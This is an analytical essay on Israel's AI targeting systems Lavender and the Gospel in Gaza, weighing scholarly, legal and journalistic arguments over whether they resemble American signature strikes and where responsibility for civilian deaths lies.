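After the bombing of Gaza began, Suchman argued in a 2024 essay for the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, that the case for AI had shifted its emphasis from precision to the rate at which a military could produce targets. The essay concerns the Gospel and does not use the term signature strike. Her main evidence is a statement by the Israeli military's spokesman, Daniel Hagari, that "the emphasis is on damage and not on accuracy". RUSI also judged that Israel's use of AI had been more about speed than accuracy.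 But Rosen's article notes that Israeli officials were still claiming surgical precision.

Renic and Schwarz (2023) had already written of the Gospel, in *Inhuman-in-the-loop*, that "target expansion, not refinement, is the point and outcome of such systems", though their post does not compare it with signature strikes. Sariel's book, as quoted by +972 Magazine, supports their claim about the purpose of such systems. He wanted a machine to relieve a "human bottleneck" both in finding new targets and in deciding to approve them.

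Rosen explains that killing a junior suspect has little military effect, so an army that has to spend analysts' scarce time on each target will usually leave junior suspects alone. She argues that AI removes that constraint. One of the officers told Abraham much the same in testimony that The Guardian quoted, saying that with a junior militant, "you don't want to invest manpower and time in it".

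In the NZ Herald article, a former military leader who worked on the systems said that the Gospel did a week's work in 30 minutes. Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli military until January 2023, said that it used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, but that in the 2021 war the machine generated 100 a day, and the military attacked half of them. That would be a 730-fold increase in the rate. But Israel attacked several thousand targets in the 2014 war, more than a list growing by 50 a year could have supplied, so Kochavi's baseline probably left out targets that forces found during the fighting.

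The number of targets Israel attacked is a better measure of what happened in 2023. Some of the figures come from Rosen, and others from Ben Daniel's essay *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, which +972 published on 30 November 2026.

| Period from 7 October 2023 | Targets | Average per day | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 48 hours | 1,500 | 750 | Ben Daniel |
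| First 27 days | More than 12,000 | About 440 | Just Security |
| First 35 days | 15,000 | About 430 | Ben Daniel |
| Just over two months | Roughly 25,000 | About 400 | Just Security |

The 35-day total was more than twice that of the 51-day war in 2014. But the daily pace was highest at the start, when the military was presumably working through targets it had approved before the war. The figures therefore suggest that AI helped more by supplying new targets than by speeding up the bombing. Rosen says that Israel would run out of targets in earlier wars, but one officer said that in this one "the targets never end", with another 36,000 waiting.

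These totals mix tunnels, buildings and people, and they do not count AI-generated targets separately. At Kochavi's 2021 rate, the machine would have generated about 3,500 targets in 35 days, less than a quarter of the total. The rest must have come from the machine working faster, from Lavender or from ordinary intelligence work.

The officers said the military had already decided to attack junior militants when it turned to Lavender, so the software did not make them targets by itself. Automation made that policy workable. It may also have made the policy more attractive, but the officers' accounts do not show this.

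### What the reviewer checks

Renic and Schwarz argue that keeping people in the process is no safeguard if the process wears down their restraint, so neither military could settle the matter by answering that a person approved every strike. They rely on the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who in 1973 named three conditions that weaken people's inhibitions against mass violence. Under authorisation, people defer to a higher authority and act without feeling that they have made a decision. Routinisation gives people fewer occasions to raise moral questions and keeps their attention on the details of the task. Dehumanisation makes moral rules seem not to apply to the victims.

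B.'s description of approving dozens of names a day closely matches routinisation. His account also fits authorisation, because he and his colleagues had permission to adopt the list as it stood. But Kelman was writing about mass atrocities in general, long before such software existed, and both conditions can arise when officers work from a paper list. To show that AI made them worse, researchers would need to compare officers who used Lavender with officers who did not, and nobody has published such a comparison. Renic and Schwarz's longer article, *Crimes of Dispassion*, develops the argument mainly for autonomous weapons, which attack without a person's approval.

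Downey describes the human reviewer as an alibi whose presence lets a military deny that it has automated killing. He also points to automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's answer, especially under time pressure. He names Jutta Weber as one of those who have observed for almost two decades that such targeting systems bypass human safeguards. Weber, a scholar of technology, co-wrote the 2017 study that dated the CIA's move to signatures.

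American practice has been moving in a similar direction. Schwarz cites a Bloomberg report on Project Maven, the US military's system for recommending targets, which found that an operator could sign off on as many as 80 targets an hour with the system, compared with 30 without it, cutting the time for each target from two minutes to as little as 45 seconds. One officer described agreeing with the system as "Accept. Accept, Accept".

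A quick review can still be a real check if the reviewer sees evidence that could show that the machine's output is wrong. For example, 45 seconds may be enough when a clear image shows a rocket launcher. According to the officers, Lavender's reviewers did not have to look at any such evidence, and listening for a man's voice could confirm only that the target was male.

Rosen compares this directly with the drone programme as a whole, not specifically with signature strikes. In Carnegie Council's *When the War Machine Decides* (2024), an interview published a week before the Lavender article, she describes a slow American process that involved several intelligence agencies, the Defense and State Departments and the White House. It still went wrong, as in the August 2021 strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians, seven of them children, but she says that "not having that process is a complete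 disaster".

In the same interview she argues that drones lowered the threshold for using force, while military AI increases "the pace and scale of killing". She says it also magnifies problems the drone programme already had, such as outdated intelligence and overly permissive criteria. She does not think this is inevitable, because commanders could use the time AI saves to pause and check each target more carefully.

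### Attacks judged one at a time

Ben Daniel extends the argument to the whole campaign. He writes that the law of war examines attacks one at a time, which reveals almost nothing about the overall result once a military produces targets by the thousand. He argues that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of separate, legally defensible decisions.

He means that the total number of civilian deaths permitted grows with the length of the list, even though the check on each attack stays the same. Suppose commanders accept up to 15 civilian deaths for each junior operative, the lower of the two limits that officers recalled from the first weeks. A hundred attacks could then kill 1,500 civilians, and a thousand could kill 15,000, without any one attack exceeding the limit. These figures are ceilings, not estimates of what happened.

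But the military set that limit, and it is not the legal test. A court that considered the attacks one by one might find many of them disproportionate, and then the existing rule would have been enough if anyone had applied it. Under other parts of international law, a court does consider a campaign as a whole. Genocide, for example, depends on an intent to destroy a group, and South Africa brought that charge against Israel at the International Court of Justice, which opened hearings in January 2024. Ben Daniel calls the war a genocide. He argues that Israel's leaders had stated their intent from the start and that AI supplied the means.

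His evidence for the second claim includes an exchange reported in the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth. About two days into the war, Herzi Halevi, then head of the military, told ministers that 1,500 targets had been hit. Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000, and Halevi answered that the army did not have that many approved targets. Netanyahu replied, "I don't care about targets. Bring down buildings."

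Ben Daniel takes this to show a gap between what the government wanted and what the army's procedures could deliver, which AI then helped close. It also suggests that Netanyahu was willing to bomb without a target list. GRIP (2025), a Belgian peace research institute, notes that the destruction might have been the same without AI, but that it is impossible to know. If it would have been the same, the software may have affected the amount of bombing less than it affected the army's ability to record each attack as a strike on an approved target.

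## Where the comparison is disputed

Some of the lawyers and analysts who dispute the comparison condemn the bombing as strongly as Ackerman and Suchman do, but they blame something other than the scoring.

### Known names, inferred membership

Signature strikes often killed people the attackers could not name. Lavender marked identified people and reportedly supplied their phone numbers and home addresses. By the usual definitions, an attack on one of them looks more like a personality strike, and Lavender's output looks more like a list of 37,000 targets for such strikes. Nobody seems to have published this objection.

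The reply is that a name identifies a man but does not show whether he is a fighter. In *The Use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the Law of Targeting* (2025), Emelie Andersin, a legal scholar at Leiden University, makes this point about facial recognition, which the Israeli military has used at checkpoints in Gaza. Andersin argues that the technology can match a face to a person already in a database but cannot determine his status under the law of war. The same is true of a phone number or an address.

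In personality strikes, surveillance was used to find a man already chosen as a target, whereas with Lavender, Israel also used it to choose the target. This difference applies only to men whom nobody had assessed individually. If Israel had tracked a senior commander for years, an attack on him was an ordinary personality strike, whatever score Lavender gave him.

The name still matters because it makes a target easier to check. An analyst who knows a man's name can look up his job or ask an informant about him, while a drone crew following a stranger can do little except keep watching. Investigators can also find out afterwards whether a named man was a fighter. Mistakes about people on Lavender's list were therefore easier to avoid than mistakes about strangers followed by drones in Pakistan, and are harder to excuse if nobody checked.

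### More evidence or more proxies

Israel had much more data than American analysts had in Pakistan. The Americans worked with drone video and partial phone records, and SKYNET's training data included only seven confirmed couriers. In *„Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system“*, Rehak lists satellite images, phone locations, video surveillance, payments and family relations among the data that Israel could combine. In an analysis for RUSI, Noah Sylvia calls the result "as close to perfect intelligence as possible in a modern combat environment".

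The contrast is only partial. According to figures Andersin cites, American forces used biometric data to capture or kill 1,700 people between 2008 and 2017. But biometrics identify people a military has already recorded, so they help more with personality strikes than with finding unknown militants.

Sylvia argues that a model able to sift more intelligence than analysts can would reduce unintended deaths, if more data brings more accuracy and the model rarely raises false alarms. Whether more data brings more accuracy depends on what the data are about. A photograph of a man carrying a rocket and an intercepted order to fire it are separate pieces of evidence about what he does, but a hundred more calls to his brother are not. Human Rights Watch concluded that the four Israeli digital tools it examined, including Lavender and the Gospel, use "faulty data and inexact approximations".

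Andersin objects that such systems find correlations and cannot establish causes. That alone is a weak objection, because a correlation can be good evidence. Wearing a uniform, for example, is evidence that someone is a soldier, even though it doesn't cause them to be one. Her objection is stronger when conditions change and earlier correlations may no longer hold, as when the war made it common to move house and change phones.

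Sylvia's best argument about data is that analysts should assess whom a strike killed and feed the result back into the models. He found no indication that the Israeli military was doing this, and the officers said it had stopped damage assessments for junior militants. Without that feedback, a model will repeat its errors however much surveillance data it receives, and may get worse as conditions change. In this respect, Israel's richer data gave it no advantage over the Americans, who in effect counted dead military-age men as combatants.

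### A first step or the decision itself

Two Israeli legal researchers, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, dispute the critics' account of what Lavender did. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Battlefield* (2024), they call the process that +972 described "a very preliminary one". After an intelligence officer proposes a target, they write, it goes to a "target room", where legal advisers, operational advisers, engineers and more senior intelligence officers check the facts and the legality of an attack, and sometimes reject it. On this account, a high score led to an inquiry rather than replacing it. They still call the reported 20-second check "alarming" if accurate, and accept that automation bias is hard to avoid in intense fighting.

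The war crimes researcher Christopher Elliott tried to reconcile the Israeli account with the soldiers' testimony in an article for Opinio Juris. He thinks the Israeli side correctly describes what the tools were for and how the process should work, while the soldiers describe what happened in the first weeks. He hypothesizes that a tool for gathering intelligence became "a validation tool", whose suggestions commanders approved without much deliberation.

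Elliott's main evidence is the pace of the bombing. The air force said it hit 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. Mimran had said that the command responsible for Gaza had close to 50 lawyers at most, working in rotation. Elliott guesses that perhaps ten were reviewing targets at any one time, and finds it implausible that they could have reviewed them diligently.

On those numbers, each target would have had about 17 minutes of one lawyer's time. That is short for a decision about a bomb in a crowded city, but it is 50 times as long as 20 seconds, and the military had probably approved many of these targets before the war. According to the officers, the military began letting staff adopt Lavender's lists automatically more than a week after the 100 hours ended. Elliott's calculation makes a hurried review likely in the first days, but it does not cover the weeks when staff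 reportedly relied on Lavender most.

In the comments under the article, Brian Cox, a former military lawyer, objected that commanders can apply the law without a lawyer reading every file, and that Elliott was making grave accusations on the word of anonymous sources. Elliott replied that Israel cites legal review as a reason to consider its air strikes lawful, so it was fair to ask whether the review took place. He also pointed out that the military's own statements matched much of what the sources had said. But the statements and the sources agree more on what the tools do than on how carefully anyone checked the results, which is the part Cox doubted.

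In Sylvia's account of the targeting cycle, analysts first collect and clean the data, then identify a target, ideally confirming it with a different kind of intelligence. Planners choose the weapon and the time, and lawyers and a commander approve the strike. If the analysts pass on a name marked "Hamas operative" without the intelligence behind it, the lawyers can weigh the expected civilian deaths but have little basis for questioning whether the man belongs to Hamas. Sylvia suspects that legal advice sometimes amounted to checking whether the predicted deaths were below the limit.

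American signature strikes also went through review, so the existence of a target room does not invalidate the comparison. The comparison would fail if someone had looked for independent evidence that each man was a fighter. Mimran and Dahan describe a procedure that requires this, but the officers said nobody had to do it for junior militants.

### Buildings are a poorer fit

Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, argue that criticisms of one military AI system do not always apply to another. The comparison with signature strikes suits Lavender better than the Gospel, because signature strikes and Lavender both identify people as targets based on their behaviour, while the Gospel identifies structures such as tunnels and bridges.

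The legal test is different too. An object is a lawful target if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage. A rocket launcher in a shed can meet that test regardless of who owns the shed. Mimran and Dahan add that, according to the military, the Gospel gives analysts the information behind each recommendation so that they can examine it. The officers described no such examination of Lavender's junior targets.

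The comparison fits better when the Gospel lists a family home. Elliott thinks the system gathers reports about a militant and identifies the place that keeps appearing in them, which would often be his home. Wood and colleagues cite reporting that its data include the movements and behaviour of individuals and groups. The argument for bombing the house is then no stronger than the evidence against the man. The complaint about power targets is different, namely that the military chose to hit civilian buildings, not that software mistook them for military ones.

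### What the law asks in Gaza

American strikes in Pakistan and Yemen raised questions of sovereignty and self-defence, namely whether the local government had consented and whether the threat to the United States was imminent enough to justify force. Neither question is central to the dispute over Lavender, which concerns how Israel chose its targets in a war already under way. Heller's question is the part of the American debate that applies here, because it asks which signatures make someone a lawful target within an armed conflict.

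Commentators disagree about what a score would have to predict for a strike to be lawful. Lisa Wiese and Charlotte Langer, in Verfassungsblog's *Gaza, Artificial Intelligence, and Kill Lists* (2024), write that if Hamas fighters lack combatant status, Israel may attack them only while they are actively engaged in hostilities, and that it cannot assume this of men asleep at home. On that view, even a perfect list of members would not justify bombing them there. Under status-based targeting, membership of the armed wing is enough. James Joyner, a professor of security studies and former US Army officer, takes the second view in Outside the Beltway's *Israel Used AI Machine ‘Lavender’ To Target Hamas*. He calls it "frankly an absurd notion" that fighters become noncombatants when they go home while Israeli soldiers remain targets at all times.

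Andersin concentrates on direct participation in hostilities. Deciding whether someone is taking part requires judging their actions and intentions in context, and she doubts that programmers can turn this into code. Her objection is strongest if Wiese and Langer's stricter rule is correct, since surveillance data can predict membership more easily than participation. She thinks the systems' output can inform a decision, as long as a person then makes the legal assessment.

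The law treats a person as a civilian in case of doubt. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots invokes this rule in its criticism of ranking Gaza's population as potential targets. The rule protects each person separately, though it sets no percentage, so a good average for the whole list cannot satisfy it. For example, a list of 37,000 names would be 90% correct if 30,000 of them were 98% correct and the other 7,000 only 56% correct, but each of those 7,000 men would be almost as likely to be a civilian as a militant.

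The duty to take precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Andersin notes an argument that an army with facial recognition may even have to use it for this purpose. Her article concludes that checking only a target's sex would raise "serious" legal concerns, even if it happened only occasionally. She is firmer in a later Lieber Institute post, *Israel's Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*, where she writes that such a check could never comply with the principle of distinction. She also argues there that it is unlawful to keep using a flawed system without safeguards when civilian deaths are foreseeable. She proposes slowing decisions down and restricting such systems where many civilians are present.

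On proportionality, Andersin argues that no fixed number of permitted deaths can determine whether an attack is lawful, because what counts as excessive depends on the military advantage of that attack. She cites a 2020 experiment in which academic and military experts could not agree on the maximum acceptable loss of civilian life. Sylvia points out that the United States also used a fixed limit, the "non-combatant casualty cut-off value", in Iraq and Afghanistan, although Western militaries tolerated far fewer civilian deaths than the numbers reported for Israel.

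Woodcock and Rehak take a harsher view in their paper "Automating civilian harm" (June 2026), arguing that using Lavender leads to systematic violations of the law of war. Woodcock accepts that Lavender is not a weapon and belongs to an early stage of the "kill-chain". But she says that everyone above the threshold becomes a target, and that the results eventually reach the attack schedules of aircraft, artillery and ground troops.

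If the violations follow from that design, careful officers could reduce but not prevent them. Wiese and Langer make the weaker claim that tools like Lavender may make violations more likely, because people decide how to build and use them. The officers described a loosely trained model and a review that caught few of its mistakes, which fits both views. The same software would have led to fewer wrongful attacks with a higher threshold and a thorough review of each name, which favours the weaker claim.

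### Who answers for a mistake

Human Rights Watch and others have warned of a "responsibility gap", in which officers escape blame because they could not understand or control the system. Wiese and Langer deny that one exists. They argue that programmers must choose training data that will not teach the system to mark civilians, commanders must supervise how their staff use it, and the officers who approve targets must verify them. They suggest that the reported inclusion of civil defence workers in the training data, the blanket approval of Lavender's lists and the 20-second check may each have breached one of these duties. An officer who had control but did not use it cannot claim that he lacked it. The state is responsible for its armed forces' conduct in any case, and owes compensation for violations.

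Mimran and Dahan also hold the commander responsible, but they say they are not proposing criminal liability for designers. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, grants that some military AI may raise conceptual hurdles for individual responsibility. These positions can be reconciled, because a state can be responsible without anyone proving what a particular officer knew, whereas a criminal court would need that proof. That proof may be hard to obtain when a programmer, a commander and a reviewer have each contributed to a mistake. Wiese and Langer make a good case that the law covers all three, but secrecy can keep the evidence out of court, as it has kept the files on the CIA's strikes from the public.

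### Scoring or policy

Joyner doubts that Lavender was worse than what came before it. He writes that a 90% success rate is "wildly higher than I would have guessed", and that he has a "strong sense" that American forces in Iraq, Afghanistan, Yemen and elsewhere were wrong considerably more often. He says this is because Israel knew Hamas better than the United States knew its enemies. This explanation is plausible, but he gives no figure for the American success rate.

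In the leaked Pentagon report, nearly 90% of the people killed over five months were not the intended targets, but this figure can't be compared directly with Lavender's accuracy rate. Lavender's rate is the share of sampled names that staff judged correct before any attack, while the Pentagon's figure is a share of the people killed. Suppose that 1,000 attacks on men from a list that is 90% correct each kill the man and five bystanders. Of the 6,000 dead, 5,000, or 83%, are not the intended targets. The same campaign could therefore be 90% accurate by Lavender's measure and look almost as bad as the American one by the Pentagon's. A fair comparison would need an American check of names on a target list, or an Israeli count of who died.

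The same invented campaign can help to separate the harm done by wrong scores from the harm done by policy.

| Illustrative case | Attacks | Wrongly marked men killed | Bystanders killed | Civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List 90% correct, five bystanders per attack | 1,000 | 100 | 5,000 | 5,100 |
| Same list with the wrong names removed | 900 | 0 | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| Original list, one bystander for every two attacks | 1,000 | 100 | 500 | 600 |
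| A tenth as many names, five bystanders per attack | 100 | 10 | 500 | 510 |

Removing every wrong name would prevent about 12% of the civilian deaths, while attacking the same men where fewer people were nearby would prevent 88%. The real numbers are unknown, but wherever each attack kills several bystanders, where the men are attacked and how many civilian deaths are permitted will matter more than a 10% error rate.

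This supports Joyner's view that the focus on AI is "really a distraction" from people's decisions about homes and civilian deaths. Sylvia likewise blames failures of accuracy or discrimination "solely on human choices", and he adds in an essay for IEMed (2025) that a military's procedures ultimately determine what its AI systems do. The officers' testimony also supports this view, as B. did not attribute the changes in the limit on civilian deaths to the software.

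The last row of the table is harder to attribute to people alone, because Lavender supplied the names. In +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, the technology reporter Brian Merchant says the problem is "what the AI lets militaries do", including giving them a rationale for violence they already wanted. Joyner thinks the Israeli military would have made the same calculation about homes and civilian deaths if people had picked the targets. That may well be true, but without Lavender the military would have had far fewer names to apply the calculation to.
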